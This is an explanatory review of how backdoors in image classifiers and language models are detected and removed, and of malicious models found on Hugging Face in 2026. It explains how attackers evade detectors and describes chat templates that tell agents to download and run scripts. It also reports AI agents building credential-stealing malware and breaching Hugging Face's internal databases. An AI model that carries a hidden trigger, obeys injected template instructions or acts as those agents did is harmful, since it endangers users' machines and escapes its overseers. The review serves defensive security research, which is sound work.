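A search inside the network can avoid assumptions about what the trigger looks like. Iwahana and colleagues work with the features that reach the last layer. For each class k, they compute the smallest shift s that would send every clean picture into that class:

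(w_k − w_j) · (s + z_i) ≥ 0 for every picture i and every other class j

Here z_i is the list of features for picture i, and w_k and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small shift marks the attacker's class. Standard software can find the single best solution to this problem, whereas a search over pixels can give different results from different starting points.

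The activations of a language model can also reveal a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into a larger number of separate features. Some of these features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger and needed triggered prompts to find them.

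A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations trained to separate two kinds of text, is a simpler tool that may work without knowledge of the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Some of the probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not mention the trigger. Because a probe detects the backdoor when the trigger arrives, it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for deciding whether to download one. An attacker who knows the probe might also train the backdoor to evade it.

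Other detectors read the weights and run nothing through the model. Yu and colleagues look only at the last layer of an image classifier. During training on a triggered picture, each step adds to the target class's weights an amount proportional to

(1 − p) · f

where f is the picture's list of features and p is the probability the model currently gives to the target class. The additions continue until p is close to 1, and they can leave that class with larger weights than the others. The trace differs between networks. In some of the models that Yu and colleagues examined, the average weight rose. In others, the class's added constant was the largest, or only the spread of its weights was unusual. Their program, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures.

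In tests on more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 12 network designs and 20 kinds of trigger, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. It took about a millisecond per model. No rival method detected more than about 64%. These results are excellent, but they come from DFBScanner's own designers, who chose its measures by how well they revealed backdoors. DFBScanner would probably miss the attack of Ji and colleagues, because the developer trains the last layer and the attacker never touches it.

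A researcher can also train a classifier to detect backdoors, instead of choosing the measures by hand. The researcher trains many models, some with backdoors, and then trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart using their weights or their outputs on selected inputs. Each training example is a trained model, so this takes a lot of compute when the models are large. The classifier may also miss backdoors that differ from the ones it was trained on.

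### The TrojAI trials

The most independent evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that began work in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on clean and backdoored models that it kept hidden from the teams. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis was much faster and did best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. On large, complex networks, the traces that backdoors left in the weights became too faint.

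The main measure was the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for trigger inversion by three teams, led by Purdue University, the research institute SRI and Indiana University:

| Models tested | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
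|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–21 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Text models for various tasks, 2021–22 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detectors, 2022–23 | 0.93–0.96 | – | – |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Classifiers of Android apps, 2023 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Classifiers of network traffic, 2024 | – | 0.71 | – |
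| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss most backdoored models. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, such a detector would catch only 37% of the backdoored models at a 1% false-alarm rate. If it were set to catch 95% of them, it would also wrongly flag 37% of the clean models.

The detectors also had to estimate the probability that each model had a backdoor, and some were badly overconfident. TrojAI scored these estimates on a measure where lower is better and always answering "50%" would score 0.69. Indiana's detector scored 6.19 in one of the image rounds. SRI's scored 0.65 on network traffic, hardly better than the constant answer.

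SRI's score fell from 0.99 on Android apps to 0.71 on network traffic, in rounds three months apart. This fits the programme's general finding that a detector that works in one domain often fails in another. The teams had to do a lot of new work each time the type of model changed. Reese and colleagues also report that trigger inversion had acceptable results in more than half of the rounds.

Detection was harder because clean models also have weaknesses. A classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut in much the same way as a planted trigger. One analysis of a clean model for overhead images found that its performance on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. Such weaknesses are real, but finding one is not evidence that someone tampered with the model.

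The Indiana team studied why some backdoors are easier to detect than others. It compared the inputs and answers of the ordinary task with those of the backdoored task, and showed that the distance between the tasks grows when inexact versions of the trigger also work and when the backdoor changes answers on inputs without the trigger. An attacker who keeps these side effects small therefore helps the model pass both the accuracy test and the detector.

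### Fainter backdoors and unfamiliar attacks

Detectors often do worse when somebody other than their designers chooses the attack. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) poisoned the smallest share of the training data that still made the backdoor reliable. Their models classified CIFAR-10 images, and no attack in the table below lowered average clean accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

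One method builds on MMBD, an existing detector that needs no clean pictures. For each class, MMBD searches for an input that gives the class the largest possible lead in score over the runner-up. A backdoored model tends to respond too strongly to its trigger, so the attacker's target class usually has the largest lead. But a class the attacker did not target can also have a large lead if it is easy to recognise, which may hide the target class or cause a false alarm.

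Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the search uses features that the class normally depends on, which they learn from ten clean pictures per class. They use a simple linear classifier to show why this helps. The weights of a class without a backdoor are a combination of its own training examples, so its best score falls to zero if the search can't use anything resembling those examples. Part of the weights of the attacker's class came from triggered pictures of other classes, and the search can still use that part.

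The table gives percentages. A detection counts only if the detector also names the right target class:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | MMBD | Improved MMBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 28 | 48 | 14 | 4 |
| Small patch | 90 | 54 | 82 | 92 |
| One pixel | 100 | 38 | 100 | 100 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 26 | 56 | 90 | 88 |
| A different pattern for each picture | 44 | 34 | 76 | 84 |
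| Pattern on correctly labelled pictures | 0 | 74 | 30 | 76 |
| Reduced range of colours | 0 | 40 | 0 | 36 |

Neural Cleanse did well on the patch and single-pixel triggers, which suit its assumptions, but found none of the backdoors in the last two rows. Its false-alarm rate rose to 90% on a harder collection with 40 classes. Another detector flagged every model, including the clean ones, until Yang and colleagues gave it a threshold.

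Published detection rates depend heavily on how much data the attacker poisons, and attackers have every reason to poison less to avoid detection. The paper introducing UNICORN, a trigger-inversion method meant to cover many kinds of trigger, reported 95% detection of the patch attack with 5% of the data poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, UNICORN detected 54%. When Yang and colleagues raised the share to 10%, the original MMBD's detection rate for the colour trigger rose from 0% to 66%.

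Attackers can also train a model to hide the differences that detectors look for. In one such attack, the attacker trains the model until a second network has difficulty distinguishing triggered inputs from ordinary ones by their internal features. The original MMBD detected none of these backdoors, and the improved version detected 40%. The improved version also raised the detection rate from 4% to 60% against an attack on pre-trained feature extractors that hides triggered inputs among ordinary ones.

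Yang and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat existing detectors. The attacker adds the trigger to some pictures without changing their labels, which teaches the model to respond to the trigger only when the original object belongs to a chosen class. The improved MMBD's detection rate for the patch fell from 96% to 70%, and to 46% with more of these correctly labelled pictures. On a vision transformer, it was 20%.

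Each rate comes from five runs on each of ten models. Runs on the same model are not independent, so a rate near 90% has a standard error of up to about nine points. The 4% false-alarm rate also comes from only ten clean models, far too few to show how often the detector would flag an honest publisher's model.

### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because a program can't adjust tokens gradually, as it can pixels. BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner in TrojAI, avoids this problem by searching for the response the attacker trained the model to give. Training a model to answer the trigger with a fixed sentence links the sentence's words so strongly that the model tends to complete it when a tester adds just its first token to an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token and looks for a continuation that stays highly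 probable across many unrelated prompts.

In its developers' tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger. BAIT also scored 1.00 in both versions of a TrojAI round, the second time without adjustment. The attacks in all these tests used a fixed response, which BAIT tries to reconstruct. A model that writes insecure code in many different ways has no single sentence for it to reconstruct.

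This limitation helps explain why Reese and colleagues are so pessimistic about language models in the TrojAI report, despite the perfect scores. They call the security of these models an unsolved problem, because a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and they consider the older detection methods obsolete for such models.

Malware scanners cannot detect a backdoor in a model's weights, so researchers at Microsoft built a scanner for this purpose, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues. It has the model generate text, which may repeat poisoned examples from its training, then picks out recurring phrases and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and answers. The scan requires no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for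 models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases.

The scanner relies on the model having memorized a fixed trigger. It may miss a trigger that depends on context, or one the attacker has trained the model to ignore unless it is exact. If the attacker edits the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples to recover.

Generating text gave only a weak signal on the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, so *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also ranked the 512 texts with its own activation-based method. The only relevant text ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A person reading the top of the list might have noticed it.

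Li and colleagues treat detection as a search for the tokens that make the model's answers most harmful:

best trigger = the token sequence m that maximises harmfulness(answer to m followed by an ordinary prompt)

This method needs a program that can score harmfulness. It is suited to detecting a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests, but would miss one that makes the model recommend a particular stock or switch to German.

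Attackers now also target LoRA adapters, small add-on files that store changes to a language model's weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical adapter stores about 65,000 numbers, compared with the layer's 16.8 million weights. The user adds the adapter to a base model that may itself be trustworthy. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, from November 2026, presents a two-stage method for detecting such models before deployment. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector, uses a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored adapters.

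A user can also compare the model's answers with and without the adapter, but an adapter is supposed to change them, so a difference is not suspicious in itself. Red Hat (2026) reproduced an attack in which an adapter made a model secretly send data out while writing a normal reply. The company proposes blocking it with controls in the platform that runs the model, which can limit what a backdoored model can do even if no scanner has detected it.

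### Why most flagged models would be honest

A detector that performs well in a trial can still be wrong about most of the models it flags in a public collection, because about half the models in a typical trial have backdoors, while backdoored models may be very rare in the collection.

Suppose one model in 10,000 is backdoored, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a scan of 10,000 models, it can expect to flag

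- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 backdoored models
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 honest models

That is about 105 clean models flagged for each backdoored one, so a flagged model would have less than a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. Even with the rates that Yu and colleagues report for DFBScanner, the ratio would be about 98 to 1. For flagged models to be evenly split between clean and backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Testing ten clean models, or even a thousand, cannot establish a rate that low.

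Running a second detector on the flagged models would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. With the same two rates, it would leave about 1.1 clean models for each backdoored one and still catch 90% of the backdoors. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because a model with a natural weakness may set off both detectors.

A pass is more reassuring if the 95% detection rate applies to the attack in question, because it would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000. It gives no assurance against a backdoor that the detector cannot find. An attacker can download the same public detectors and keep adjusting a model until it passes.

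### Removing a backdoor

A user who suspects that a model has a backdoor may prefer to repair it, especially if replacing it would be expensive. If trigger inversion has produced a likely trigger, the user can add it to clean pictures, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the model on the altered pictures. Neural Cleanse included this kind of repair.

Pruning removes the neurons that the backdoor depends on. The ideal guide is how much the trigger changes each neuron's output:

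change in neuron i = average of [output for x with the trigger − output for x]

A user who does not know the trigger cannot measure how much it changes each neuron's activation, and has to guess which neurons to remove. Fine-Pruning, an early method, removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, on the theory that they serve the trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest. Later methods choose neurons that are sensitive to noise or have large weights. Iwahana and colleagues found that the neurons chosen in these ways are often not the ones the trigger affects most, so pruning can damage useful neurons and leave the backdoor in place.

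Their own method uses the small shift s that identified the attacker's class. They add s to the features of clean pictures, as the trigger would, and fine-tune the model to still give the original answers. In their tests on three image collections, this suppressed backdoors better than earlier methods and kept clean accuracy high. Like a detector, the method must first identify the right class, so it can't counter an attack that leaves no unusually small shift.

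Attempts to remove backdoors from language models have had uneven results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that disturbs a model's activations during training. It removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did, and it did not require knowing the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and use it to remove an unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms.

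In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by pushing the models' activations in a chosen direction while they ran. A direction built from the generic questions that had worked for detecting sleeper agents did no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* similarly found that the features that recognised a trigger did not necessarily control the response. Suppressing other features later in the computation did stop the triggered language switch.

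Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage their pushes did to a model's written answers. A good score after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the model still works properly. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because weaknesses the defender cannot see may remain.

### Hashes, signatures and fragile watermarks

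An integrity check tests whether a model file is the one its publisher released, without trying to recognise a backdoor. Because an attacker may be able to replace a published hash along with the file, publishers also use digital signatures.

A model usually consists of several files, including its weights, settings and chat template. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect a change to any file. The publisher can sign with a long-lived key or through a service that links the signature to an account and records it in a public log.

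A signature does not protect against a dishonest publisher, or against an honest one who unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, point out that code review and lists of software components do not reveal backdoors either, and that many models lack a record of where they came from. With such a record, an investigator would at least know which data and earlier models to examine.

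Ji and colleagues raised a practical objection to signatures in 2018. Developers often convert a model to another software framework or store its weights at lower precision, and either step breaks the signature even if the model behaves the same. For instance, the number 0.1 is stored as about 0.1000000015 in the common 32-bit format and 0.0999756 in the 16-bit format.

Current practice gives each version of a model its own hash and signature, rather than trying to recognise an original and its conversion as the same model. Whoever makes the conversion has to sign the result. If the original publisher releases the converted files, the user can check them directly. If a volunteer made them, the signature shows only that the files are the volunteer's, so a cautious user would download the signed original and convert it themselves. Signatures identify files but don't show how a model will behave,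 since an attacker can design a backdoor that stays dormant until the conversion. In CertiK's demonstration, even an unconverted file with a matching hash behaved differently on another machine.

A fragile watermark is meant for customers who can only query a model that someone else runs, and so cannot check its hash. While the model is known to be intact, its owner finds inputs whose answers would change if the weights were altered even slightly, such as pictures very close to the boundary between two classes, and records the answers. The customer later submits the same inputs and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. If an alteration had an independent 50% chance of changing each answer, ten inputs would detect it 99.9% of the time.

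A fragile watermark breaks after any fine-tuning or rounding, including changes the owner made for good reasons, whereas a watermark that proves ownership has to survive fine-tuning. A dishonest service that recognised the test inputs could also pass the check by sending them to an untouched copy of the model. Like a hash, a fragile watermark compares the model with an earlier version, so it will not detect a backdoor that was already present when the owner recorded the model's answers.

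## What has been found in public model repositories

Researchers planted the backdoors in the trials described so far, so the results do not show how often people download tampered-with models. Surveys of public repositories and investigations of real attacks give some idea. Nearly everything they have found was malicious code or hidden text packaged with a model, rather than a backdoor in its weights.

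### The Caffe Model Zoo and early reuse

In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks. It listed 39 models, mostly for image recognition. An entry normally gave a web address for the weights and a hash, which the Zoo's download script checked correctly. But 22 entries had no hash to check. For a well-known model called Network in Network, the published hash did not match the file. That entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

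The model's author had changed the published hash once, but neither version matched the file. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had later updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash, and they did not think the mismatch was an attack. A maliciously swapped file would have produced the same mismatch, and apparently nobody would have reported it. Scripts also converted the Zoo's models for at least six other software frameworks, so an altered file could have reached people who had never visited the Zoo.

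Ji and colleagues found in a 2016 count of machine-learning projects on GitHub that 13.7% reused one of five popular networks. VGG alone was used in 931 projects, twice as many as the next network. These figures show how far a bad copy of one of these networks might have spread, but they don't measure how many projects received one.

### A scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports five malicious models, about one in 655,000, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the following day. All five were GGUF files, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer.

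Two of the models came from one account and had a Windows program hidden after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it ignored the program. Four days after creating the repositories, the attacker changed both chat templates so that the models would begin every reply with a command that extracted and started the program if the user ran it. The program could control the computer remotely, steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

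The other three models, from a second account, were identical copies of one another. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, their template added a false instruction telling an agent to download a script and run it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that loading any of the five did no harm by itself. The user had to run the printed command or have given an agent permission to run commands.

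The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title is therefore too strong. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Also, anyone who downloaded the first two models before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would prompt them to start it.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, because its listed hash matched that of the malicious file.

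### Counterfeits and credential thieves

Other attacks in 2026 used programs that run when a user loads a model. Some models need special code, which their publishers supply alongside the weights and the user must agree to run. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined this practice across five sharing platforms and regard it as a critical security concern.

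The security company Pluto Security found attackers exploiting it in a campaign that began in September. The attackers published 31 repositories through seven accounts and disguised most of the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known language model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports more than 32,000 downloads. Of these, 28,412 were of a single repository that contained no neural network. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and removed any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

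Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers also watched nine compromised machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. After Hugging Face removed the first group of repositories, 19 more appeared within days.

In November, the software-security company JFrog investigated an account that had published a supposed version of Llama, another well-known language model. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog concluded an AI agent had built and uploaded the fake model. The agent then tested the program on its own machine, and the test published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the account released a second model, this time with no weights. Hugging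 Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The most downloaded of these malicious repositories was a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May. The attacker copied the genuine model's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded a data-stealing program onto Windows machines. The script worked only if the user ran it, so again the number of downloads doesn't reliably indicate the number of infections.

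### Code around a model and behaviour in its weights

Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. The 2026 attacks described above all involved tampering with code, if the chat template counts as code.

| What the attacker alters | How it takes effect | Effect on a benchmark score | How a user could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script or Pickle file | Runs on the user's computer at loading | None, if the weights are genuine | Read or scan the code |
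| Data after the weights | Does nothing until something extracts it | None | Compare the file's length with where the weights end |
| Chat template | Adds text to the conversation | None, if the test avoids the trigger or bypasses the template | Read the template |
| Weights | Change the answer to triggered inputs | Very small, if the trigger is rare | No reliable method |

Like a backdoor, malicious code can leave a benchmark score unchanged, but the reason is simpler. The code acts on the computer and doesn't change the model's answers, so a counterfeit with genuine weights gets the same score as the original. The fake Qwen2, which contained no network, would have failed any benchmark, but a user has to load a model before testing it, and by then the script would have run.

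A backdoor in a template can be easier to expose by testing. The trigger in the three identical models was the phrase "What is", which appears in many test questions. A benchmark would have set it off if it used the supplied template, but not if it sent questions straight to the model, because that tests only the weights.

File scanners inspect code and file formats, and they miss many threats even there. According to Antipov, the scanners that Hugging Face uses, from Protect AI and JFrog, searched for known malware and dangerous formats but did not recognise what the fake Qwen2's script would do. The second model in JFrog's case also drew no warning. Other sites may not scan files at all, since Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners when *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested them.

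Malspark's scan covered 572,184 chat templates and checked for data in places where a GGUF file should have none, all without running a model. Scanning of this kind would not reveal a backdoor in the weights, however much it improved. Düzgün's accompanying tool can rebuild an infected file without the hidden program or the malicious template, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

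### The search for a weight backdoor with real victims

A limited search of reports published up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor in a model's weights against real victims. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which the altered model spread false information. The demonstrators uploaded the model to a public hub, where it looked just like the original. This shows that an altered model can get onto a hub, but it doesn't establish that a criminal has profited from one.

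In a passage on backdoored models, Verma and Patel also write that real incidents on Hugging Face and GitHub have highlighted the risk, but incidents involving only malicious code would fit that description too. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that many of the suspicious models in an earlier investigation seemed to come from a South Korean research network and may have been security researchers' tests rather than attacks.

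How much this silence proves depends on how likely anyone would be to notice. Suppose that N public models have a backdoor in their weights, and that each has an independent chance s of somebody finding it, confirming it and publishing the result. Then

P(no report) = (1 − s)ᴺ

If s is zero, there will be no reports whether there are no backdoored models or a million. If s is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 backdoored models will be reported, and it takes about 3,000 such models to bring the chance of no reports down to 5%. As with a perfect test score, the absence of reports is strong evidence only against there being more than roughly 3/s backdoored models.

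Nobody has measured s, but there are good reasons to think it is small. Malspark's scan adds nothing to it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a common route by which a model goes from a public site into an agent that can use tools, without anyone necessarily screening the weights. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of detection methods against several kinds of attack, including one built to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor.

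A complete scan of Hugging Face with today's detectors would also produce about 33,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, making any real backdoors hard to pick out. Microsoft tested its scanner on clean models and on models that its own researchers had backdoored. This is a sensible way to test a scanner, but it provides little evidence about what strangers have uploaded.

Backdoors are also hard to confirm. Investigators can identify a cryptocurrency miner by its running process and its payments to a wallet, but a backdoored classifier produces a wrong answer, which untampered classifiers also do. An investigator who found a trigger would still have to show that somebody planted it, because untampered models also have exploitable weaknesses. And if the attacker has not yet used the backdoor, there are no victims to report it.

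### Easier methods or unnoticed attacks

One explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. The person behind the fake Qwen2 models needed only a script and a plausible name. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes an even cruder method, in which attackers set up 3,501 Spaces, the pages where Hugging Face users host small applications, to promote fake cheats for computer games. At least one of the installers contained a program for stealing data. A weight backdoor takes much more work, because the attacker has to alter a model without spoiling it, persuade somebody to use it, and then get the trigger into its input. Even then, the model can act only through the systems its owner has connected it to.

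Attackers took up malicious templates quickly, which fits this explanation. Pillar Security, an AI security company, publicly demonstrated the technique in July 2025, and Düzgün found it in real attacks 16 months later. Weight backdoors, by contrast, have been publicly known since 2017. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because anyone who opens a malicious template can read it, so its use is far more likely to be discovered.

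The alternative explanation is that weight backdoors are already in circulation and nobody has noticed. This is believable because nobody remarked on the hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, and because investigators found the fake Qwen2 models through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. If it took that mistake to expose a campaign that ran miners on other people's servers, a quieter attack could go unnoticed for much longer.

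Attackers have also had opportunities to alter models that people already trust. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer showed an attacker could impersonate the automatic account that converts models to the Safetensors format to replace other people's models. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's internal databases and obtained service credentials. The company saw no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

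The first explanation is better supported, because it accounts for the attacks investigators have found without assuming others they haven't. But those attackers mostly wanted money or passwords quickly, so their choices are a poor guide to what an intelligence service, or a supplier targeting a particular customer, might do. For that kind of attacker, a method that leaves no malicious code to find could be worth the extra work.

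Agents may also make weight backdoors more attractive to ordinary criminals. A backdoor in a chatbot can produce only text, but an agent with command-line access can act on that text. The three identical models were meant to exploit this. Their author put the instruction in the template, where a simple program can find it. Zeng and colleagues got a similar result in the laboratory by editing a few neurons. If sites start checking templates routinely, attackers will have a reason to learn this harder method.
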